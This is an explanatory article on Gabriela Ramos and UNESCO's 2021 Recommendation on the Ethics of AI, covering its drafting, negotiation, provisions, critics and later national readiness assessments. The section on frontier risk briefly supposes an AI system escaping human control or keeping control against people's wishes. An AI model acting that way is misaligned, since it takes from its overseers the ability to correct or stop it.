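# Gabriela Ramos and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

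## From the OECD to UNESCO: how the Recommendation was drafted and adopted, 2019–2021

Gabriela Ramos (born 1964) is a Mexican economist and diplomat who became Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences at UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, in July 2020. She oversaw the later drafting of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's General Conference adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation sets out values, principles and policies for governments to follow when they develop, use or regulate AI. UNESCO asks states to follow it, but it is not binding and no court can enforce it against them. UNESCO presents it as the first global standard on the subject. Two years earlier, a smaller group of countries had agreed on principles for AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),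 where Ramos then held a senior post.

### The OECD and G20 principles

Ramos joined Mexico's foreign ministry in 1988, according to Mexico News Daily's *Meet the Mexican economist who could be the next head of UNESCO*. She later ran the Mexico City office of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and then moved to its Paris headquarters. The OECD is a body in which mostly wealthy countries compare policies and agree on common standards. By 2019 she was chief of staff to its Secretary-General, Angel Gurría, and the organisation's sherpa to the G20, the group of large economies. A sherpa negotiates for a leader or an organisation ahead of a summit. The OECD's 2020 biographical note, *Ms. Gabriela Ramos*, described her as responsible for the organisation's contributions to the G20, the G7 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC.

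The OECD's contributions to the G20 in 2019 included a set of principles on AI. According to an OECD speaker in IGF's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the transcript of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the OECD set up an expert group in 2018 with members from about 20 governments, from business, trade unions, civil society and engineering bodies, and from other international organisations, including UNESCO. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* puts the group at more than 50 people. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's 36 member countries adopted the principles, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The G20's trade and digital economy ministers followed on 8–9 June with principles drawn from the OECD's. Both sets are non-binding. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse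 AI principles* lists the themes of the G20 principles: inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The G20's leaders endorsed the principles in Osaka at the end of June.

It is hard to establish how much of this was Ramos's doing. *Gabriela Ramos*, a profile on the World Economic Forum's website, lists the adoption of the AI principles among the G20 outcomes to which she contributed, along with international tax reform and a target for women's employment. The OECD's own list of her G20 work, in a 2020 note, includes the gender target, a forum on surplus steel capacity, and analysis of climate and growth, but not AI. According to OECD (2019), Gurría addressed the leaders at the Osaka summit about the AI principles, while Ramos spoke at a summit event about the gender pay gap. As sherpa, she was in charge of the channel through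 which the principles passed from the OECD to the G20, so it is fair to say she contributed to their adoption. There is no good evidence that she shaped their content, which came from the expert group and the member governments.

Forty-two governments had adopted the OECD text, and the G20 added a few large ones, but most of the world's states had no part in either. Experts began drafting a recommendation for UNESCO the following year. Their *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) says in its preamble that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

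### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science, culture and communication, is best known for its World Heritage Sites. In 2019 it had 193 Member States. Their representatives meet every two years in the General Conference, where each state has one vote. The Conference sets the organisation's policies, elects an Executive Board and appoints the Director-General, who heads the permanent staff, or Secretariat. Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister, was Director-General the whole time the Recommendation was being drafted, and Ramos worked under her.

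The General Conference can propose international rules to Member States as conventions or recommendations, and UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) sets out the requirements for each. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that later ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, and states do not ratify it. The Conference uses it to set out principles and norms and to invite Member States to apply them through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow.

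A government may decline to apply a recommendation, but every Member State, however it voted, must submit a new one to its competent national authorities within a year of the end of the session. It must also report to the General Conference on the action it has taken, and the Conference considers and comments on these reports. (The 1996 edition sets the first reporting deadline at two months before the next ordinary session, though UNESCO may since have changed this.)

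Under the same rules, adopting a recommendation takes at least two sessions of the General Conference. At the first, states use a preliminary study to decide whether the subject needs international regulation and in what form. They vote on a text no earlier than the next ordinary session. The Director-General must send governments a preliminary report at least fourteen months before that session opens, collect their comments at least ten months before, and send out a final report at least seven months before. If the Conference wants a special committee of government experts to review the draft, the committee must convene at least four months before the session. The 41st session opened on 9 November 2021, and each stage of the work on AI narrowly met these deadlines.

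### The mandate and the experts' first version

COMEST, UNESCO's standing commission on the ethics of science and technology, supplied the preliminary study on AI in 2019. That November, the General Conference passed 40 C/Resolution 37 at its 40th session. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a working document for the drafters, records that the resolution instructed the Director-General to prepare a standard-setting instrument on the ethics of AI "in the form of a recommendation" and submit it to the 41st session. The Member States had therefore settled the instrument's subject and non-binding form eight months before Ramos took office.

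In March 2020, Azoulay appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group, with 24 independent members from all of UNESCO's regions and a 24-month mandate. Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* identified its chair as Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria. India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* reported that Gill, a former Indian diplomat, was also a member. The COVID-19 pandemic kept the experts from meeting in person, so they wrote their first version online in about six weeks, between the end of March and the beginning of May. That version is dated 15 May 2020 and has the same basic structure of values and principles as the final text.

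Ramos arrived at UNESCO in July 2020. *Interview Of The Week*, by the journalist Jennifer L. Schenker, dates her leadership of UNESCO's work on AI ethics from that month, and *Gabriela Ramos*, a page on the organisation-chart website The Org, gives the same start date. Better evidence comes from *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*, by UNSCEB, the board of UN agency heads. It describes a meeting that month, chaired by Guy Ryder, head of the International Labour Organization, at which Ramos moderated the discussion of a joint UN contribution to the draft Recommendation. The first version of the draft Recommendation was then about two months old. UNESCO had led the group that wrote the contribution, working with eleven other UN bodies, including the human rights office, UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union.

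### Consultation and the September 2020 draft

She arrived in the middle of a public consultation on that version, which ran from June to August 2020. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 responses to an online questionnaire, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, and about 500 more in workshops that partner organisations ran for citizens and other interested groups. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. These are large numbers for a text of this kind, but the comments came from fewer than 2,000 responses and participants, and their number does not show how many had any effect.

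The experts revised their text in August and finished in early September. The new draft is dated 7 September 2020, two days before the fourteen-month limit. On its cover, UNESCO acknowledged the support of the Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences and of the bioethics section, neither of which is acknowledged on the cover of the May version. This is the first mention of Ramos's office in the drafting documents. "Support" seems the right description, since the 24 experts were still writing the text.

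### The negotiation between governments

The text then passed to the Member States, few of which responded at first. Forty-eight, a quarter of the membership, sent written comments by the deadline of 31 December 2020, as did two observers. The Secretariat worked these comments into the draft in January and February 2021. In March it sent governments the result, UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021), which set out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas.

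Azoulay then convened the special committee of technical and legal experts, this time nominated by governments to speak for them. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the committee, which met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), by Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, is the fullest account of the meetings. About 300 people took part, representing 102 Member States, a little over half the membership. There were also 49 observers, including the Holy See and the United States, which were not members of UNESCO.

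In five days of talks in April, delegates got through only about the first 25 of 141 paragraphs, and they left several of those in brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. With only the June session left, Al Mulla arranged informal consultations. Over three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries met on twelve days, for more than 40 hours in all, and worked through over 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134. Al Mulla also held states to a rule they had accepted in April, under which they could raise only substantive amendments that were highly important to their countries and preserved the effectiveness of a non-binding text. Because the consultations could not make decisions, the full committee approved the paragraphs one by one in June, and any state could ask to reopen a point. Russia and Iran did so most often.

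Several of the arguments were about how much force a voluntary text could have. Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" in the clause recommending that states apply the provisions. Some delegations thought the words unnecessary, but the committee agreed to add them. In the last big dispute, over the responsibilities of businesses, most delegates opposed weakening the language much because the text was non-binding and now included the word "voluntary". They gave a similar answer when Russia and Iran wanted a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, saying that the Recommendation could not override national law anyway, so there was no need to dilute it. The same governments would probably not have accepted such wording in a treaty.

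Iran and a few others wanted a passage against "unilateral coercive measures", chiefly economic sanctions, but most of the committee refused because the subject lay outside UNESCO's mandate. Delegates also worried that ethical principles might displace human rights law. The chair of the Ad Hoc Expert Group assured them that this was not the intention, but they still insisted on a clear ranking, with human rights law first and ethics as guidance where technology moves quickly.

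Geingos's report, which refers to Ramos by her title, records two occasions when she spoke on a disputed point. The more important concerned two tools that the draft asked UNESCO to develop: the Ethical Impact Assessment, a procedure for examining the likely effects of a particular AI system, and a methodology for assessing how ready a country is to apply the Recommendation. Russia wanted both to be available only "upon request" and argued that the section on monitoring put too much weight on evaluation, which it said was not UNESCO's business. Many states disagreed, pointing out that the text already referred to "interested Member States". Asked to respond, Ramos told the committee that such practical tools were part of UNESCO's mandate and that it had developed similar ones for earlier instruments. The provisions stayed, and Russia reserved its position. After Ramos clarified the other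 point, delegates kept the names of UNESCO's own ethics bodies in a paragraph while cutting a long list of other organisations from it.

Both 2020 drafts had cited the OECD and G20 principles in the preamble among existing frameworks. In June 2021 the committee moved that passage out of the text and into an annex of the rapporteur's report, because of the same dislike of lists. Iran objected, wanting the references removed completely.

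### Adoption, and the count of 193 or 194 states

The committee finished on 25 June 2021, the date on UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In August, the non-governmental organisation Global Partners Digital noted in its commentary, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), that many states had stressed in the talks that the instrument was entirely voluntary, but it expected the instrument to carry "significant normative value". The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, and Azoulay presented it to the public two days later, according to OODA Loop's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement* (2021). The published version, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the Russian phrase "on a voluntary basis".

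Later profiles of Ramos tend to credit her with the whole process. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos*, for example, says she spearheaded the adoption "by 194 nations". A word like that is defensible for the sixteen months from July 2020, when she ran the part of the Secretariat that supported the experts' revision and every session of the negotiation, and defended the assessment tools when Russia challenged them. But the Member States gave the mandate, a group appointed by Azoulay wrote the first version, and government delegates under Al Mulla worked out the final wording.

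The figure of 194 adopting states also needs correcting, because it applies UNESCO's later membership to an earlier decision. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, the Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without a counted vote, so any number of adopting states is really the number of UNESCO members. In November 2021 that was 193, the figure in UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. By the next session, in November 2023, it was 194, the figure in Yonah's *The First Meeting of the Unesco Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2024), because the United States, an observer at the 2021 talks, had rejoined.

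## What the Recommendation asks governments to do

Most of the Recommendation's paragraphs on policy open with "Member States should". The text addresses governments both as users of AI and as makers of the rules for everyone else who uses it (paragraph 4). It also gives ethical guidance to companies, universities and individuals, but much of that guidance depends on governments passing laws to back it.

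### How the text is built

The Recommendation covers systems that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This includes machine learning, where a system picks up patterns from data, and methods based on planning, search and explicit reasoning. The wording is also broad enough to cover the general-purpose chatbots that reached the public a year later. UNESCO declined to fix a single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology (paragraph 2).

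The Recommendation defines the life cycle of an AI system as running from research and design to disassembly and termination, including trade, financing and maintenance. An "AI actor" is any person or organisation involved in at least one stage, including end-users. A clause about AI actors therefore applies to the company that trains a model, the ministry that buys it and the clerk who uses it, and the Recommendation rarely assigns separate duties to each.

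The Recommendation's values are "motivating ideals" (paragraph 10), its principles make them more concrete, and its policy areas list what governments should do to act on them (paragraph 48). For example, human dignity is a value, and privacy is a principle that protects it (paragraph 32). Under the policy area on data, people should be able to see and erase their personal data in AI systems, with some exceptions (paragraph 73).

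The Recommendation's four values are human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Its ten principles are proportionality and "do no harm", safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, public awareness, and governance that involves many groups and adapts to change.

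### The principles with practical force

The proportionality principle (paragraphs 25–26) is the closest the Recommendation comes to a test that an official could apply. Anyone choosing an AI system should be able to show that the method is proportional to a legitimate aim, does not infringe the four values or violate human rights, suits the context, and has a rigorous scientific basis. Where harm is possible, a risk assessment and preventive measures should follow. In UNESCO's September 2020 draft, the test applied only to the choice of an AI method. The adopted version also covers the choice to use AI at all, so an official has to consider doing the job without it.

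The Recommendation covers safety and security in a single paragraph (27). It defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack, and calls for preventing both throughout the life cycle, but does not assign the job to anyone. The only method it mentions is privacy-protecting access to good data for training and validating models. Better data would help with a medical model that fails on patients unlike those it was trained on, but would do little to stop someone from using a model to write malware.

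Under the principle of human oversight (35–36), governments should ensure that a person or an existing legal entity can always be held responsible for any stage of an AI system's life. People may cede control to AI in limited contexts because it works better, but they must make that decision themselves and remain responsible. The principle covers oversight by the public as well as by individuals. The principle of responsibility (42–43) assigns liability to AI actors according to their role and calls for audits, traceable systems and protection for whistle-blowers.

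The transparency provisions (37–41) help individuals most. People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to get the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff with the power to correct it (38). A meaningful explanation should accompany any decision whose effects are lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise more than low-risk (40). Privacy, safety and security can justify less openness. The September 2020 draft gave people a "right to be aware" of decisions informed by algorithms. The adopted text weakened this to "should be fully informed" but added the member of staff who can correct mistakes.

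### Gender, environment, culture and data

Several of the eleven policy areas deal with matters that most sets of AI principles barely touch. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, found that sustainability and solidarity appeared less often than other principles. The Recommendation gives the environment its own policy area (84–86). Governments and businesses should assess the carbon footprint and energy use of AI systems and the raw materials they require, and reduce their impact. Governments should also make sure that AI actors favour efficient methods. If the environmental damage would be disproportionate, "AI should not be used", a clause that is missing from the September 2020 draft.

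On gender (87–93), governments should set aside public money for schemes that support girls and women, include a gender action plan in national digital policy, and offer incentives for women to enter AI research and company leadership. They should also keep stereotypes out of AI systems. The September draft listed sexual orientation and gender identity among the grounds for equal dignity and inclusion (13, 19). The adopted lists omit both and end with "any other grounds".

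The culture chapter (94–100), which is mainly about languages, encourages governments to use AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages, and to study whether automated translation and voice assistants are driving small languages and dialects out of use. Governments should also press technology companies to make local content easier to find, and assess how AI affects the owners of works used to train it (98–99). The data chapter (71–77) asks governments to keep checking the quality of training data, give extra protection to sensitive records such as health and biometric data, promote open data, and encourage companies to share data for research and public benefit, though few are likely to do so unless they are paid or forced to.

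### The firmest provisions, and how they changed

Three provisions come close to prohibitions. AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" (26). The Recommendation defines neither term, but social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the score. People should not, "as a rule", leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems (36). Governments should not give AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property or be sued, because responsibility "must always lie with natural or legal persons" (68).

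The experts included the rule on legal personality in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), and it changed little after that. The other two rules were added later.

| Text | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Life-and-death decisions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | No clause | No clause |
| September 2020 | No clause | A human makes the final decision (26) |
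| June 2021 | AI "should not be used" for either (26) | A human makes the final decision, also where effects are irreversible or hard to reverse (26); as a rule, no ceding of such decisions to AI (36) |
| November 2021 | Same as June | Same as June |

Both provisions therefore became stronger between September 2020 and June 2021, after the experts handed the draft to governments. The drafts do not show who proposed either change. Governments accepted a clause against mass surveillance in the same talks in which some of them fought to keep the text voluntary. The lack of a definition of mass surveillance probably helped, since a government can always describe its own surveillance as targeted.

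Other changes in those months went the opposite way. The September draft listed "weaponization" as an ethical issue raised by AI (2c) and called for an international legal framework (85). UNESCO's June 2021 text omitted the framework and listed "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, instead of weaponization. The rule on life-and-death decisions could apply to autonomous weapons, but no clause mentions them.

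South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* described the clause on scoring and surveillance as a ban. It quoted Ramos, who named no country, as saying that such technologies "are invasive and they infringe on human rights and fundamental freedoms". "Ban" is too strong, because the text is voluntary and says "should not". IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

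### An example: deciding welfare claims

Paragraph 62 of the Recommendation lists welfare among the uses of AI that are sensitive for human rights, along with law enforcement, employment, health care and the courts. This would include a ministry's use of an algorithm to approve, refuse or stop housing benefit.

Before buying anything, the ministry should assess whether AI is appropriate for the job, which method to use, and whether that use would breach the state's human rights obligations, in which case the ministry should prohibit it (57). An impact assessment should examine the effects on poor and marginalised claimants, give citizens a say and include external review (50, 53). If it finds a potential risk to human rights, as it surely would here, the ministry and its supplier should test the system broadly before release, in real-world conditions if needed (51). They should also check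 the training data, because an algorithm trained on years of unfair refusals will tend to repeat them (66).

Once the system is running, claimants should be told that an algorithm is involved, be given reasons for a refusal and be able to reach someone who can overturn it (38). Losing housing benefit can lead to eviction, which is hard to reverse, so a human should make the final decision (26). The ministry should keep monitoring the algorithm, the data and the people involved (52), while an oversight body, such as the data protection authority, monitors the wider social and economic effects (62).

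If the system wrongly refuses people, the government should investigate and provide redress (55), including an effective remedy for discrimination (29). That requires records good enough to trace what happened (43) and a person or organisation, not the software, to take responsibility (35, 42). These duties last until the ministry retires the system, because the Recommendation counts termination as part of the life cycle.

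A ministry that follows all of this must still settle the hardest questions itself. The Recommendation doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a deadline for appeals, or specify whether payments continue during an appeal. An official who approves one of the algorithm's refusals every minute would arguably satisfy the demand for "final human determination", because the text doesn't specify how much time or information the official needs.

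### What the text covers of frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk is the large-scale harm they could cause, for instance by helping someone make a weapon, enabling major cyberattacks or escaping human control. The Recommendation has no clause specifically for these dangers, but a few of its clauses could apply.

Paragraph 55 is the most relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. Under it, governments should work with researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate potentially malicious uses of AI. Paragraph 64 calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", and for governments and businesses to support research on safety and security risks. Paragraph 56 suggests certifying systems, with audits and re-certification if necessary. The text is least suited to loss of control. In paragraph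 36, an AI system has control because people decided to hand it over, and the drafters do not seem to have considered a system that keeps control against people's wishes.

The Recommendation contains no capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability or computing power above which a developer must take extra precautions or stop. Governments could include thresholds in standards under paragraph 64, but they would first have to write those standards.

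The Recommendation provides for testing before release, in a sentence of paragraph 51 that was not in the September 2020 draft. The sentence applies to AI systems "identified as potential risks to human rights". On a generous reading, it covers a model that gave real help with a biological weapon, because such a model would threaten the right to life. But nobody is assigned to identify such systems, developers may do the testing themselves, and no test result would block a release.

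Under the Recommendation, developers, as AI actors or as businesses, should carry out due diligence (51), monitor their systems (52), make their algorithms explainable (40) and respect their home country's ethical standards when they export (120). None of these duties is specific to frontier models, and no paragraph deals with reporting serious incidents to a regulator, protecting a model from theft or keeping the ability to shut it down. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), a paper on how to teach the subject, argues that UNESCO's recommendations stop short of holding industry meaningfully accountable, which is a fair judgment at least for frontier developers.

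The experts' May 2020 version had gone slightly further by calling for continuous research into the risks of "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms" (40). They had dropped the phrase by September, before the draft went to governments for written comments. The omission was normal for the time. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) reports that Hagendorff's earlier review of 22 guidelines found none that discussed artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.

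UNESCO later overstated what the Recommendation can do. In spring 2023, after more than 1,000 tech workers called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, UNESCO urged countries to implement the Recommendation immediately because it "provides all the necessary safeguards", The Manila Times (2023) reported. That October, a UNESCO working group held a session on how the Recommendation applied to generative AI. IGF's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023) concludes that monitoring of such systems should be mandatory, both inside companies and across society, but the Recommendation is voluntary and cannot require this.

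### Criticism of the content

Critics have mostly found the Recommendation too broad and vague. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) cites its commitment to human rights, freedoms and dignity as an example of guidance that everyone accepts but that tells developers little about what to do. The best reply is that governments are the main audience, and they need breadth. eTrade for all credits the text with listing the ethical problems specific to AI, from employment to policing, and with applying its values to policy in different sectors. Governments with very different laws can also sign up to a broad text. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that Latin American and Caribbean countries expressly aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in their Santiago Declaration. This breadth doesn't help developers, who would do better to start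 from paragraph 38 or 51 than from the list of values.

In *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, Kaushik (2021) objected that the Recommendation gives no guidance on what counts as the "appropriate measures" governments and businesses should take to monitor AI systems (paragraph 52). He also thought the aim of "peaceful use" (paragraph 5) needed explaining, and asked how a data protection authority could oversee an independent court's use of AI (paragraph 62) when higher courts already supervise it. The Recommendation names oversight bodies only as examples, and paragraph 63 calls for safeguards for judicial independence, so a state could leave oversight of courts' use of AI to a judicial body. The complaint about "appropriate measures" is harder to answer. Paragraph 52 lists what to monitor, but not how often, by whom or to what standard. A defender can only say that a ministry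 in a small island state and one in Germany could not reasonably follow the same procedure.

Global Partners Digital (2021) thought the ethical impact assessments could lead to a common standard for states and companies, but might also distract from assessments based purely on human rights. The Recommendation reduces this risk somewhat, since a state's human rights obligations should form part of any assessment (52).

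Principles can also conflict. The 2019 review of guidelines found some that demanded avoiding harm whatever the benefits and others that weighed risks against benefits. The Recommendation has traces of both approaches, since paragraph 27 refers to eliminating unwanted harms and paragraph 26 includes a test of whether a method is proportional. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of the literature on AI principles in general, likewise reports disagreement over how to apply them. In paragraph 11, UNESCO acknowledges that tensions may arise and calls for an assessment of each case. Any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This is better than the September 2020 wording, which called trade-offs inevitable and then asked people to make them "without compromising other principles".

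Paragraph 11 works well enough when a right competes with convenience or cost, but it is less useful when two rights compete. To find out whether the housing algorithm treats ethnic minorities unfairly, the ministry needs to know claimants' ethnicity, which paragraph 74 classes as sensitive data whose disclosure could cause exceptional harm. Paragraph 76 encourages standards for breaking data down by gender "and other bases" but does not specify how much the ministry may collect, so national law would have to set the limit.

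## From text to national assessments, 2022–2026

The Recommendation leaves much to national law, and governments differ widely in their capacity to write it. To help them, UNESCO launched the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) and the Ethical Impact Assessment in Prague on 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ramos had defended both tools against Russia's objections.

### How a readiness assessment works

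UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (RAM, 2023) is a long questionnaire about a whole country, with a plan for answering it. UNESCO's staff drafted it, and more than 20 outside experts helped refine it. It opens with five general questions, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them. The other questions fall into five groups, which UNESCO calls dimensions. Some need a written answer, and others need a figure, often from a public database.

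| Dimension | Sample question | Sample figure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Can regulators or courts request information about how an AI system works? | Score on a cybersecurity index |
| Social and cultural | Is there online material for training AI systems in indigenous languages? | Gender gap in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | Are there AI ethics courses for the general public? | AI patents per head |
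| Economic | Is there a strategy for dealing with AI's effects on jobs? | Share of job adverts requiring AI skills |
| Technical | Does the country help to set international AI standards? | Distance to the nearest data centre |

The legal questions are the most searching, because UNESCO asks whether a law or policy works as well as whether it exists. A country with a national AI strategy faces ten further questions about it, including whether the strategy has a budget, whether a particular body is in charge of carrying it out and whether anyone has assessed its results. Some of the figures are much less useful, such as the number of Kaggle grandmasters (people with the top rank on a data-science competition website) per head. In a small country, one person moving there could double that figure.

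None of the questions is about frontier risk, so a government could answer all of them without considering what it would do if a frontier model helped someone make a weapon.

An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with help from a national team. Ideally, the team includes UNESCO officials, several ministries, academics, civil society and business. UNESCO's outline plan, which each country can adapt, starts with securing the support of senior politicians so that ministries will cooperate. A launch event and training follow. Halfway through, the team may meet to discuss missing information, and go back to senior officials if a ministry is slow to provide it. At a final workshop, a wider group comments on the draft report. UNESCO then publishes the report online, with a roadmap of reforms it drew up in consultation with the government.

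A ministry that helps write the answers and the roadmap has many chances to soften them, even though the plan doesn't include a formal vote or sign-off by the government.

UNESCO gives no overall score and states that the aim "is not to rank countries against each other", though it leaves room for comparisons on particular topics. A total would mean little, because national teams may leave questions unanswered or use local data that are not fully comparable with other countries' figures. Officials are also more likely to admit to gaps if nobody publishes a ranking. But without a score, outsiders can't easily tell whether a country has improved. A government can ask UNESCO to repeat the assessment but doesn't have to.

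### The Ethical Impact Assessment

The RAM examines a country's laws and institutions, while the Ethical Impact Assessment examines one AI system, usually before a public body buys it. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) divides the work into two parts. The buyers first describe the system and its purpose, confirm that it is not for social scoring or mass surveillance, justify using AI at all, assign responsibilities, and plan how to consult the people the system will affect. They then record, for each of the Recommendation's principles, the safeguards in place and the likely good and bad effects.

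For the housing-benefit algorithm described earlier, the ministry could answer the questions about purpose and proportionality itself and send the technical ones to bidders. The bidders' answers would help it choose a supplier and write the contract. After launch, it should review the assessment regularly. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the completed form, which would help claimants and journalists, who rarely see why a government chose a system. However, the public body buying the system decides who answers each question, and no outside body has to approve the result.

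### Chile, from questionnaire to policy

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM. Foresight Consultancy, a Chilean firm, ran the assessment and drafted the report with help from the science ministry. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, helped pay for it. In June and July 2023, the ministry and UNESCO held discussions on six subjects, including work, democracy and regulation. More than 300 people took part.

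Chile had adopted a national AI policy in 2021, with 70 priority actions and about $32 million in public investment. UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) still identified several gaps. The data protection law dated from 1999, no single authority enforced it, and Congress had approved only four of sixty proposed amendments. No law governed the state's purchases of AI, although the public procurement agency had issued standard bidding terms for them in December 2022. Companies and public bodies did not have to tell people about their use of AI systems. Spending on research was low for an OECD country. UNESCO also reported that access to high-speed fixed internet was 70% in urban areas and 10% in rural ones.

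The report ends with 20 recommendations, each with a timetable, a priority and the institutions responsible. Some are specific to Chile, such as open databases for training models in Chilean Spanish and indigenous languages. Others are standard advice, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a technology under a regulator's supervision. UNESCO gave low priority to setting up early checks on whether the national policy was working, which is odd because so many of the RAM's own questions are about this.

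Three of the high-priority recommendations led somewhere, or at least the government and Congress acted on the same subjects:

| Recommendation | Already under way in 2023 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Update the data protection law | A bill in its final stages in Congress | Law passed; proposal to delay its start until December 2027 |
| Set up governance for AI regulation | A bill that members of Congress introduced in April | Bill still in the Senate in November 2026 |
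| Update the national AI policy | An update due by the end of 2023 | New policy launched in May 2024 |

The assessment can't have started any of this work, because all of it was in progress before UNESCO published the report. The assessment may have helped speed up the data protection law, but the bill was already close to passing. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), a Senate committee unanimously backed delaying the law by a year in October 2026 to give companies, public bodies and the new data protection agency more time to prepare.

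The evidence for an effect is strongest for Chile's national AI policy. Chile set up a ministerial committee, which first met in August 2023, as part of its work to bring the Recommendation into the policy's chapter on ethics and regulation. When the government launched the new version, with more than 100 actions planned for 2026, Azoulay said that Chile was the first Latin American state to complete the assessment and turn it into concrete action, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024). But Azoulay ran UNESCO, which had produced the assessment, and UNESCO was not the only influence. The Government of Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) takes its definition of AI from the OECD, and the official gazette, Diario Oficial (2025), traces the policy back to a diagnosis presented in 2019 and mentions Chile's early adoption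 of the OECD's standard. I think crediting UNESCO with the policy would be too generous, but the assessment probably shaped some of its content and gave the science ministry a public argument for reforms it already wanted.

To show more than that, a researcher would have to compare drafts of the policy from before and after the assessment, or interview the officials who wrote them.

UNESCO's influence on the AI bill is even harder to find. The bill bans social scoring, as UNESCO recommended, but the Senate says the European Union's AI Act inspired it. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) describes a European-style system with four levels of risk, stricter duties for AI in areas such as health and employment, and a body that can audit systems and impose fines.

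Even that design may not last. In August 2026, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that José Antonio Kast's new government planned to replace the whole text with one closer to the approaches of the United States and Singapore, to encourage investment. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that experts warned the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. The replacement had not arrived by November, so a Senate committee approved the existing bill in principle and provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. The 2023 assessment had already listed Chile's four-year presidential cycle among the main obstacles to long-term AI policy.

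Cambodia had much less under way than Chile before its assessment, so it will be a better test of the RAM. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) summarises the 2025 assessment. It mentions work on data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines, but also fragmented institutions and no finalised national AI strategy. There is little sign yet that the report has led to reforms, but a year is a short time in which to write a strategy, let alone pass a law, so this isn't evidence of failure.

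### How many countries have done it

Ramos's biography at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits her with leading the deployment of assessments "in more than 80 countries". UNESCO's published figures are lower. In 2023, it referred to work with more than 50 countries. By November 2025, the figure was over 70, according to its submission to a UN commission on science and technology (UNESCO, 2025). More countries have joined since, so 80 may well be right by now.

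All these figures include countries where an assessment is still under way, and UNESCO's submission doesn't say how many have finished or published a report. Bangladesh published its report in November 2025 and India in February 2026, as CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) noted, but Kazakhstan only launched its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). The number of published reports is therefore probably well below 70, and the number of countries that have changed a law or policy as a result is unknown.

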